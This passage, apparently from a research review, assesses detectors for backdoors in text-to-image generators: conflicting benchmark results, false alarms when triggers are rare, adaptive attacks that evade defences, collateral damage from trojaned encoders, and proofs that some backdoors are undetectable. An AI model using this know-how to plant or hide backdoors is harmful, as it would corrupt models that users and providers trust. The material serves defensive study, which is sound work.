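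PEPPER needs less computation than UFID or BlackMirror, and a small open model, Qwen3-8B, worked about as well for the rewriting as GPT-4.1. But PEPPER alters every user's prompt, even if the generator has no trojan. It also lets a malicious user keep trying. One VillanDiffusion trigger still worked on 12% of long prompts after rewriting. If each attempt had an independent 12% chance of success, the user would have a 92% chance of getting the hidden picture within 20 attempts. A detector could alert the provider after the first few attempts.

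## How far can the reported success rates be trusted?

Guan and colleagues reported an average AUROC of 90% for UFID, their black-box detector, on text-to-image models. Zhai and colleagues measured an average of 69.3% for UFID when they compared it with their own detector, NaviT2I. *Scaling Exposes the Trigger* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) reported 45.7% for UFID, slightly worse than guessing. All three groups used Stable Diffusion v1.4.

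The lowest figure comes from a comparison with SET, a new detector that multiplies the model's attention scores by several factors and records how much the output of cross-attention changes. SET learns from 1,000 clean prompts which changes are normal, and flags any prompt whose changes fall too far outside that range.

### The same detector in different tests

The table gives the AUROCs of UFID and T2IShield in tests by the designers of three other detectors. Where a cell has two figures, they are for two versions of the attack. The T2IShield figures in the first two columns are for its covariance detector, but the NDDL paper doesn't specify which version of T2IShield it tested.

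| Detector | Attack | NaviT2I tests | SET tests | NDDL tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UFID | Rickrolling | 72.9%, 69.1% | 37.4% | 61.7% |
| UFID | VillanDiffusion | 95.7%, 99.9% | 99.9% | Not tested |
| UFID | BadT2I | 47.6%, 62.4% | 28.7% | 71.4% |
| UFID | EvilEdit | 42.7% | 49.0% | 62.2% |
| T2IShield | Rickrolling | 94.1%, 80.2% | 99.9% | 86.1% |
| T2IShield | VillanDiffusion | 92.6%, 98.0% | 96.1% | Not tested |
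| T2IShield | BadT2I | 62.1%, 70.7% | 99.8% | 84.6% |
| T2IShield | EvilEdit | 57.8% | 45.0% | 85.8% |

Published results for T2IShield agree well only on VillanDiffusion, which replaces the whole picture. Li and colleagues, who designed BlackMirror, measured an F1 score of 88.6% there, slightly higher than T2IShield's designers reported. On Rickrolling, the designers reported 90.8% and 95.0% for T2IShield's two versions, but Li and colleagues measured 69.7%. On BadT2I, T2IShield was either not much better than guessing or nearly perfect, depending on who ran the test.

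Part of the drop in UFID's average comes from the choice of attacks. The 45.7% average combines 99.9% on VillanDiffusion with four results below 50%. The lowest was 13.7% on IBA, the attack from *Trigger without Trace* that uses sentence structure as its trigger. T2IShield's covariance detector did even worse on IBA, with an AUROC of 5.5%, which means that it rated a clean prompt as more suspicious than a triggered one about 19 times out of 20.

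Later groups may also have run a simpler version of UFID, without the second score that Guan and colleagues added to catch trojans such as BadT2I. Zhai and colleagues describe only UFID's comparison between pictures.

The two EvilEdit tests also use different prompts, though both take photo captions from the same collection. Zhai and colleagues started with 1,000 captions that mention a cat, put the trigger "beautiful cat" in half of them, and dropped any of those that failed to set off the trojan. In the SET tests, the triggered captions all mention a cat, while the clean ones come from the whole collection, so a detector's score could depend partly on how it responds to mentions of cats. Li and colleagues, who designed SET, also don't mention removing captions on which the trojan failed. If they kept them, a detector that ignores a trigger with no effect would be marked wrong. NaviT2I's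 AUROC on EvilEdit was 85.5% in Zhai and colleagues' test and 70.8% in the SET test.

Accuracy also depends on the threshold. Zhai and colleagues object that T2IShield's accuracy tests unrealistically assume the defender knows the type of trojan. But a threshold based only on clean prompts can work badly. With such a threshold, SET classified only 64.9% of the prompts correctly on IBA, despite an AUROC of 92.9%.

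SET's performance also depends heavily on the number of clean prompts used in training. Its average AUROC was 61.8% with 800 prompts, 95.1% with 1,000, 44.5% with 1,200 and 70.1% with 1,500. Li and colleagues suggest that too many clean prompts make the range of normal behaviour too wide. That might explain a gradual decline, but not a sudden drop followed by a rise. It seems more likely that the training is unstable, or that 1,000 happened to suit these five trojans. A defender couldn't choose the number by comparing AUROCs, because calculating them requires triggered prompts, which a defender wouldn't have.

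NaviT2I, SET and NDDL each had the best average in their own designers' tests. This can happen without cheating, because designers know how to set up their own method and may have developed it on the same attacks. A comparison between two methods is therefore more believable when a third group ran it. By that standard, NaviT2I is better than UFID and T2IShield, since it beat both on average in the SET, NDDL and BlackMirror tests. The order of those two is unclear, because T2IShield did better than UFID in the SET and NDDL tests but worse in the BlackMirror tests.

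### When triggers are rare

In most of these tests, half the prompts contain a trigger. A public image generator would probably receive far fewer. Suppose one prompt in 10,000 has a trigger, and a detector catches 98% of triggered prompts and wrongly flags 2% of clean ones. Out of a million prompts:

| Prompts | Number | Alarms |
|---|---|---|
| With the trigger | 100 | 98 |
| Clean | 999,900 | 19,998 |

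Only 98 of the 20,096 alarms are real, or about 0.5%. In general, the share of alarms that are real is

p · d / (p · d + (1 − p) · f)

where p is the share of prompts with a trigger, d is the share of those that the detector catches, and f is the share of clean prompts that it flags.

In a test with 500 triggered and 500 clean prompts, the same detector would give 490 real alarms and 10 false ones, so 98% of its alarms would be real. This share is higher only because the test has far fewer clean prompts that can set off false alarms. Accuracy and the F1 score also depend on the mix of prompts. The AUROC doesn't, but a detector with a high AUROC can still have a false-alarm rate that would be far too high in practice.

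When Li and colleagues tested BlackMirror, they put triggers in half of the prompts to "simulate realistic conditions". The next table uses their average results to show how many alarms would be real if one prompt in 10,000 had a trigger.

| Detector | Triggered prompts caught | Clean prompts flagged | Real alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| NaviT2I | 84.8% | 9.3% | 1 in 1,100 |
| BlackMirror | 95.4% | 15.1% | 1 in 1,600 |
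| UFID | 79.6% | 48.8% | 1 in 6,100 |
| T2IShield | 43.2% | 45.3% | 1 in 10,500 |

With T2IShield, the defender would do slightly better by blocking prompts at random.

A stricter threshold would reduce the false alarms, but these tests are too small to show that it would reduce them enough. A detector with a false-alarm rate of 0.3% still has a 5% chance of flagging none of 1,000 clean prompts. For half the alarms in the example to be real, the rate would have to be about 0.01%. Confirming that rate with 95% confidence would take about 30,000 clean prompts with no false alarms.

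The figure of one in 10,000 is an assumption, and the true figure depends on the trigger. A popular phrase such as "high-quality", which one of the MasqLoRA trojans used, might appear in 1% of prompts, and then a third of the alarms in the example would be real. If the model has no trojan, every alarm is false.

A defender could also examine the alarms together. The 98 real ones would share a trigger, while the false ones should involve many different words. Detectors that point to a suspicious word, such as GrainPS and NDDL, might therefore be more useful than these percentages suggest. The tests here score each prompt separately, so they don't measure this benefit.

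### Newer image generators

Most of the tests use Stable Diffusion v1.4 or v1.5, which date from 2022 and use a U-Net as the denoiser. Stable Diffusion v3.5, from 2024, uses a *diffusion transformer* instead. Its attention layers process the words and parts of the picture together, without separate cross-attention layers.

Zhai and colleagues tested detectors on v3.5 with the Rickrolling attack, as did Li and colleagues, who designed NDDL. Li and colleagues also ran tests on PixArt-α, another diffusion transformer, but don't name the attack they used. The table shows the share of prompts that each detector classified correctly.

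| Detector | v3.5, whole-prompt trojan (NaviT2I tests) | v3.5, style trojan (NaviT2I tests) | v3.5 (NDDL tests) | PixArt-α (NDDL tests) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UFID | 50.0% | 51.0% | 42.2% | 52.5% |
| NaviT2I | 88.7% | 74.3% | 83.8% | 85.5% |
| NDDL | Not tested | Not tested | 91.2% | 92.3% |

UFID failed on both models. Zhai and colleagues say that v3.5 is sensitive to small changes in the prompt, so adding a random phrase changes the picture a lot even when the trigger is present. That would explain a score near 50%, but not 42.2%. With 2,000 prompts, a result that low is very unlikely to be chance, so triggered prompts must have tended to look less suspicious than clean ones.

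NDDL remained the most accurate, though it had classified 98.2% of Rickrolling prompts correctly on v1.5. Zhai and colleagues say that T2IShield can't run on v3.5 because it needs the U-Net's attention maps. Someone could perhaps adapt T2IShield, since NDDL reads v3.5's attention weights.

Rickrolling changes only the text encoder, so the v3.5 results don't show whether any of these detectors could catch a trojan in the denoising transformer.

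The NDDL tests also cover SDXL, which still has a U-Net but is larger than v1.5. NDDL's accuracy was at least 97.2% for all five attacks, while NaviT2I's ranged from 70.8% to 96.2%. None of these comparisons includes a model later than v3.5, or any generator that companies offer only as a service. BlackMirror needs only the prompts and pictures, so it should be the easiest to try on such services, but its main tests use only v1.5.

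### Attacks aimed at a particular defence

An attacker who knows which defence a user relies on can design the trojan to evade it. Several groups have tested their own defences for diffusion models against such attacks.

| Defence | Result of the adaptive attack | The designers' reply |
|---|---|---|
| Elijah | The model never learned the trojan | The attack's two aims contradict each other |
| TERD | Detection got worse | The model also got worse at ordinary pictures, which a user would notice |
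| UFID | Detection got worse | The trojan soon stopped producing the intended picture |
| NaviT2I | Detection got somewhat worse | The trojan became unreliable and fired on clean prompts |
| BlackMirror, NDDL, SET | No adaptive attack in the main experiments | None |

(The introduction to *Scaling Exposes the Trigger* does mention adaptive settings.)

The common theme of the replies is that hiding a trojan damages the trojan or the model. This is plausible, and the adaptive attacks on classifiers by Qi and colleagues also lost some of their effect. But a defence's designers may not be the people most determined to break it, so their failure to break it is limited evidence that nobody else could.

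In the NaviT2I paper, Zhai and colleagues tied a trojan to a biblical writing style. It rarely worked and also fired on 16.3% of clean prompts, so they didn't count it as a successful attack. They suggested that cross-attention may be too simple to learn such a trigger. They didn't try sentence structure as a trigger because the necessary structures are rare in image captions.

IBA does use sentence structure as its trigger, and it puts the trojan in the text encoder, where the argument about cross-attention doesn't apply. In the SET tests, NaviT2I's AUROC on IBA was 54.9%, barely better than guessing. NaviT2I also missed most of the prompts that triggered SemBD, which uses a scene as its trigger. The designers' reply may still be right about trojans in the denoiser, but an attacker can put the trojan in another component.

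### Harm without a trigger

The attack success rate only measures what happens when the trigger is present. *When Backdoors Go Beyond Triggers* (Chen and Zhu, 2026) examines ordinary prompts without the trigger. Chen and Zhu planted the style version of Rickrolling in Stable Diffusion v1.4, with black-and-white photography as the target style. The prompt "a black and white photo of a cat" then produced a colour picture, because the trojan had damaged the model's ability to produce that style when asked for it normally.

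To measure the damage inside the text encoder, they calculated

drift(x) = 1 − cos(f_clean(x), f_trojan(x))

where f_clean(x) and f_trojan(x) are the vectors that the clean and trojaned encoders produce for prompt x. A drift of 0 means that the two vectors point in the same direction. Chen and Zhu combined 20 subjects with six phrases such as "grayscale photo", and compared these 120 prompts with 120 that used neutral phrases such as "studio photo". The average drift was 9.4 times as high for the black-and-white prompts. For a trojan that blurs pictures, prompts about blur drifted 3.2 times as much as neutral ones. For a trojan whose target was a dog, the ratio for dog prompts was only 1.5.

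The pictures also matched their prompts less well. On black-and-white prompts, the CLIP score, which measures this match, fell by as much as 0.10, or about a third, while it hardly changed on neutral prompts. The difference between the two groups was statistically significant for black-and-white photography but not for the dog trojan. Chen and Zhu offer only weak evidence for their claim that the dog trojan still did serious damage to a few prompts. Scores fell by at least 0.026 on the worst 5% of dog prompts and by at least 0.023 on the worst 5% of unrelated prompts. For the worst 1%, the drop was slightly larger on unrelated prompts.

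An average over ordinary prompts can easily hide this kind of harm. If one test prompt in 100 asks for a black-and-white picture and its score falls by 0.10, the overall average falls by only 0.001.

Chen and Zhu explain the damage with an approximation:

Δf(x₀ + δ) ≈ Δf(x₀) + J · δ

Δf is the difference between the trojaned and clean encoders' vectors, x₀ is the target phrase, and δ is a small change in meaning. The matrix J measures how quickly the difference grows as the meaning moves away from the target. The attacker trains the encoder to keep the vectors of clean prompts unchanged, so Δf(x₀) stays small. But this training also pulls many triggered prompts towards the target, which makes J large near it. The vectors of phrases with a similar meaning can therefore shift a lot even if the target phrase's vector hardly moves.

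These results apply to attacks that retrain the text encoder. The personalisation attack that learns only a new word vector had almost no effect on other prompts. Chen and Zhu didn't test trojans in the denoiser. They compared the trojaned encoder with one fine-tuned without a trojan, but they tested the second only on general prompts, so they can't rule out that ordinary fine-tuning also distorts some styles.

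This matters for repair because a method that only disables the trigger could reduce the ASR to zero and leave the styles damaged. Chen and Zhu make this argument about T2IShield's repair but don't test it. They propose retraining the encoder to match a clean one on a wide range of prompts. A defender who has the clean encoder could simply restore it, unless the model's publisher also customised the encoder for legitimate reasons.

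### What a proof of undetectability covers

Experiments can only test a detector on known attacks. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues instead asked whether some trojans are impossible to detect, in their 2022 paper *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*. They call a trojan undetectable if every efficient test D satisfies

| Pr[D(clean network) = 1] − Pr[D(trojaned network) = 1] | ≤ negl(n)

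D outputs 1 if it classifies the network as trojaned. n sets the level of security, like the length of a cryptographic key, and negl(n) is a quantity that shrinks faster than 1/n, 1/n² or any other inverse power of n. The test therefore does essentially no better than guessing.

Their broadest result applies to any classifier, but only when the defender has black-box access. It assumes the existence of *one-way functions*, which are easy to compute but hard to reverse. Digital signatures rest on the same assumption. The trojan activates on inputs that carry a valid signature, which only the attacker can produce. The defender can't efficiently find even one input on which the trojaned classifier differs from the original. Someone who can read the weights might notice the part that checks signatures.

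The result for white-box access is stronger but covers far fewer networks. It applies to *random Fourier features*, a method that uses one hidden layer with random weights and trains only the output layer. The attacker chooses hidden weights that look random but contain a secret pattern, then trains the network in the normal way. Even a defender with all the weights and training data can't efficiently detect the trojan, assuming that *continuous learning with errors* is hard. This roughly means that nobody can efficiently find a certain kind of hidden wave pattern in what looks like random noise. Goldwasser and colleagues prove a similar result for networks with one hidden layer of random ReLU units, assuming instead that *sparse principal component analysis* is hard.

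If these assumptions hold, no efficient detector can find every trojan in every network. But the white-box proofs don't cover Stable Diffusion, whose denoiser and text encoder have many trained layers instead of a single random one. They also don't show that existing trojans such as BadT2I or EvilEdit are undetectable. The definition applies to a defender who tests the network without knowing the trigger. NaviT2I and NDDL have an easier task, because they examine the model while it processes a prompt that may contain the trigger.

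An undetectable trojan isn't necessarily impossible to remove. Goldwasser and colleagues do show that an attacker can build a network whose trojan survives fine-tuning by gradient descent. But in a 2024 paper, *Oblivious Defense in ML Models*, Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues prove that a defender can sometimes neutralise a trojan without detecting it. Their methods require the correct answers to follow a suitable mathematical pattern. If the correct answer is a linear function f, for example, then

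f(x) = f(x + r) − f(r)

for any r. The defender can choose a random r, send the network x + r and r, and subtract the answers. The network never receives x itself, so a trigger in x is unlikely to activate the trojan. No similar formula gives the right picture for a prompt, so this proof doesn't provide a way to clean an image generator.
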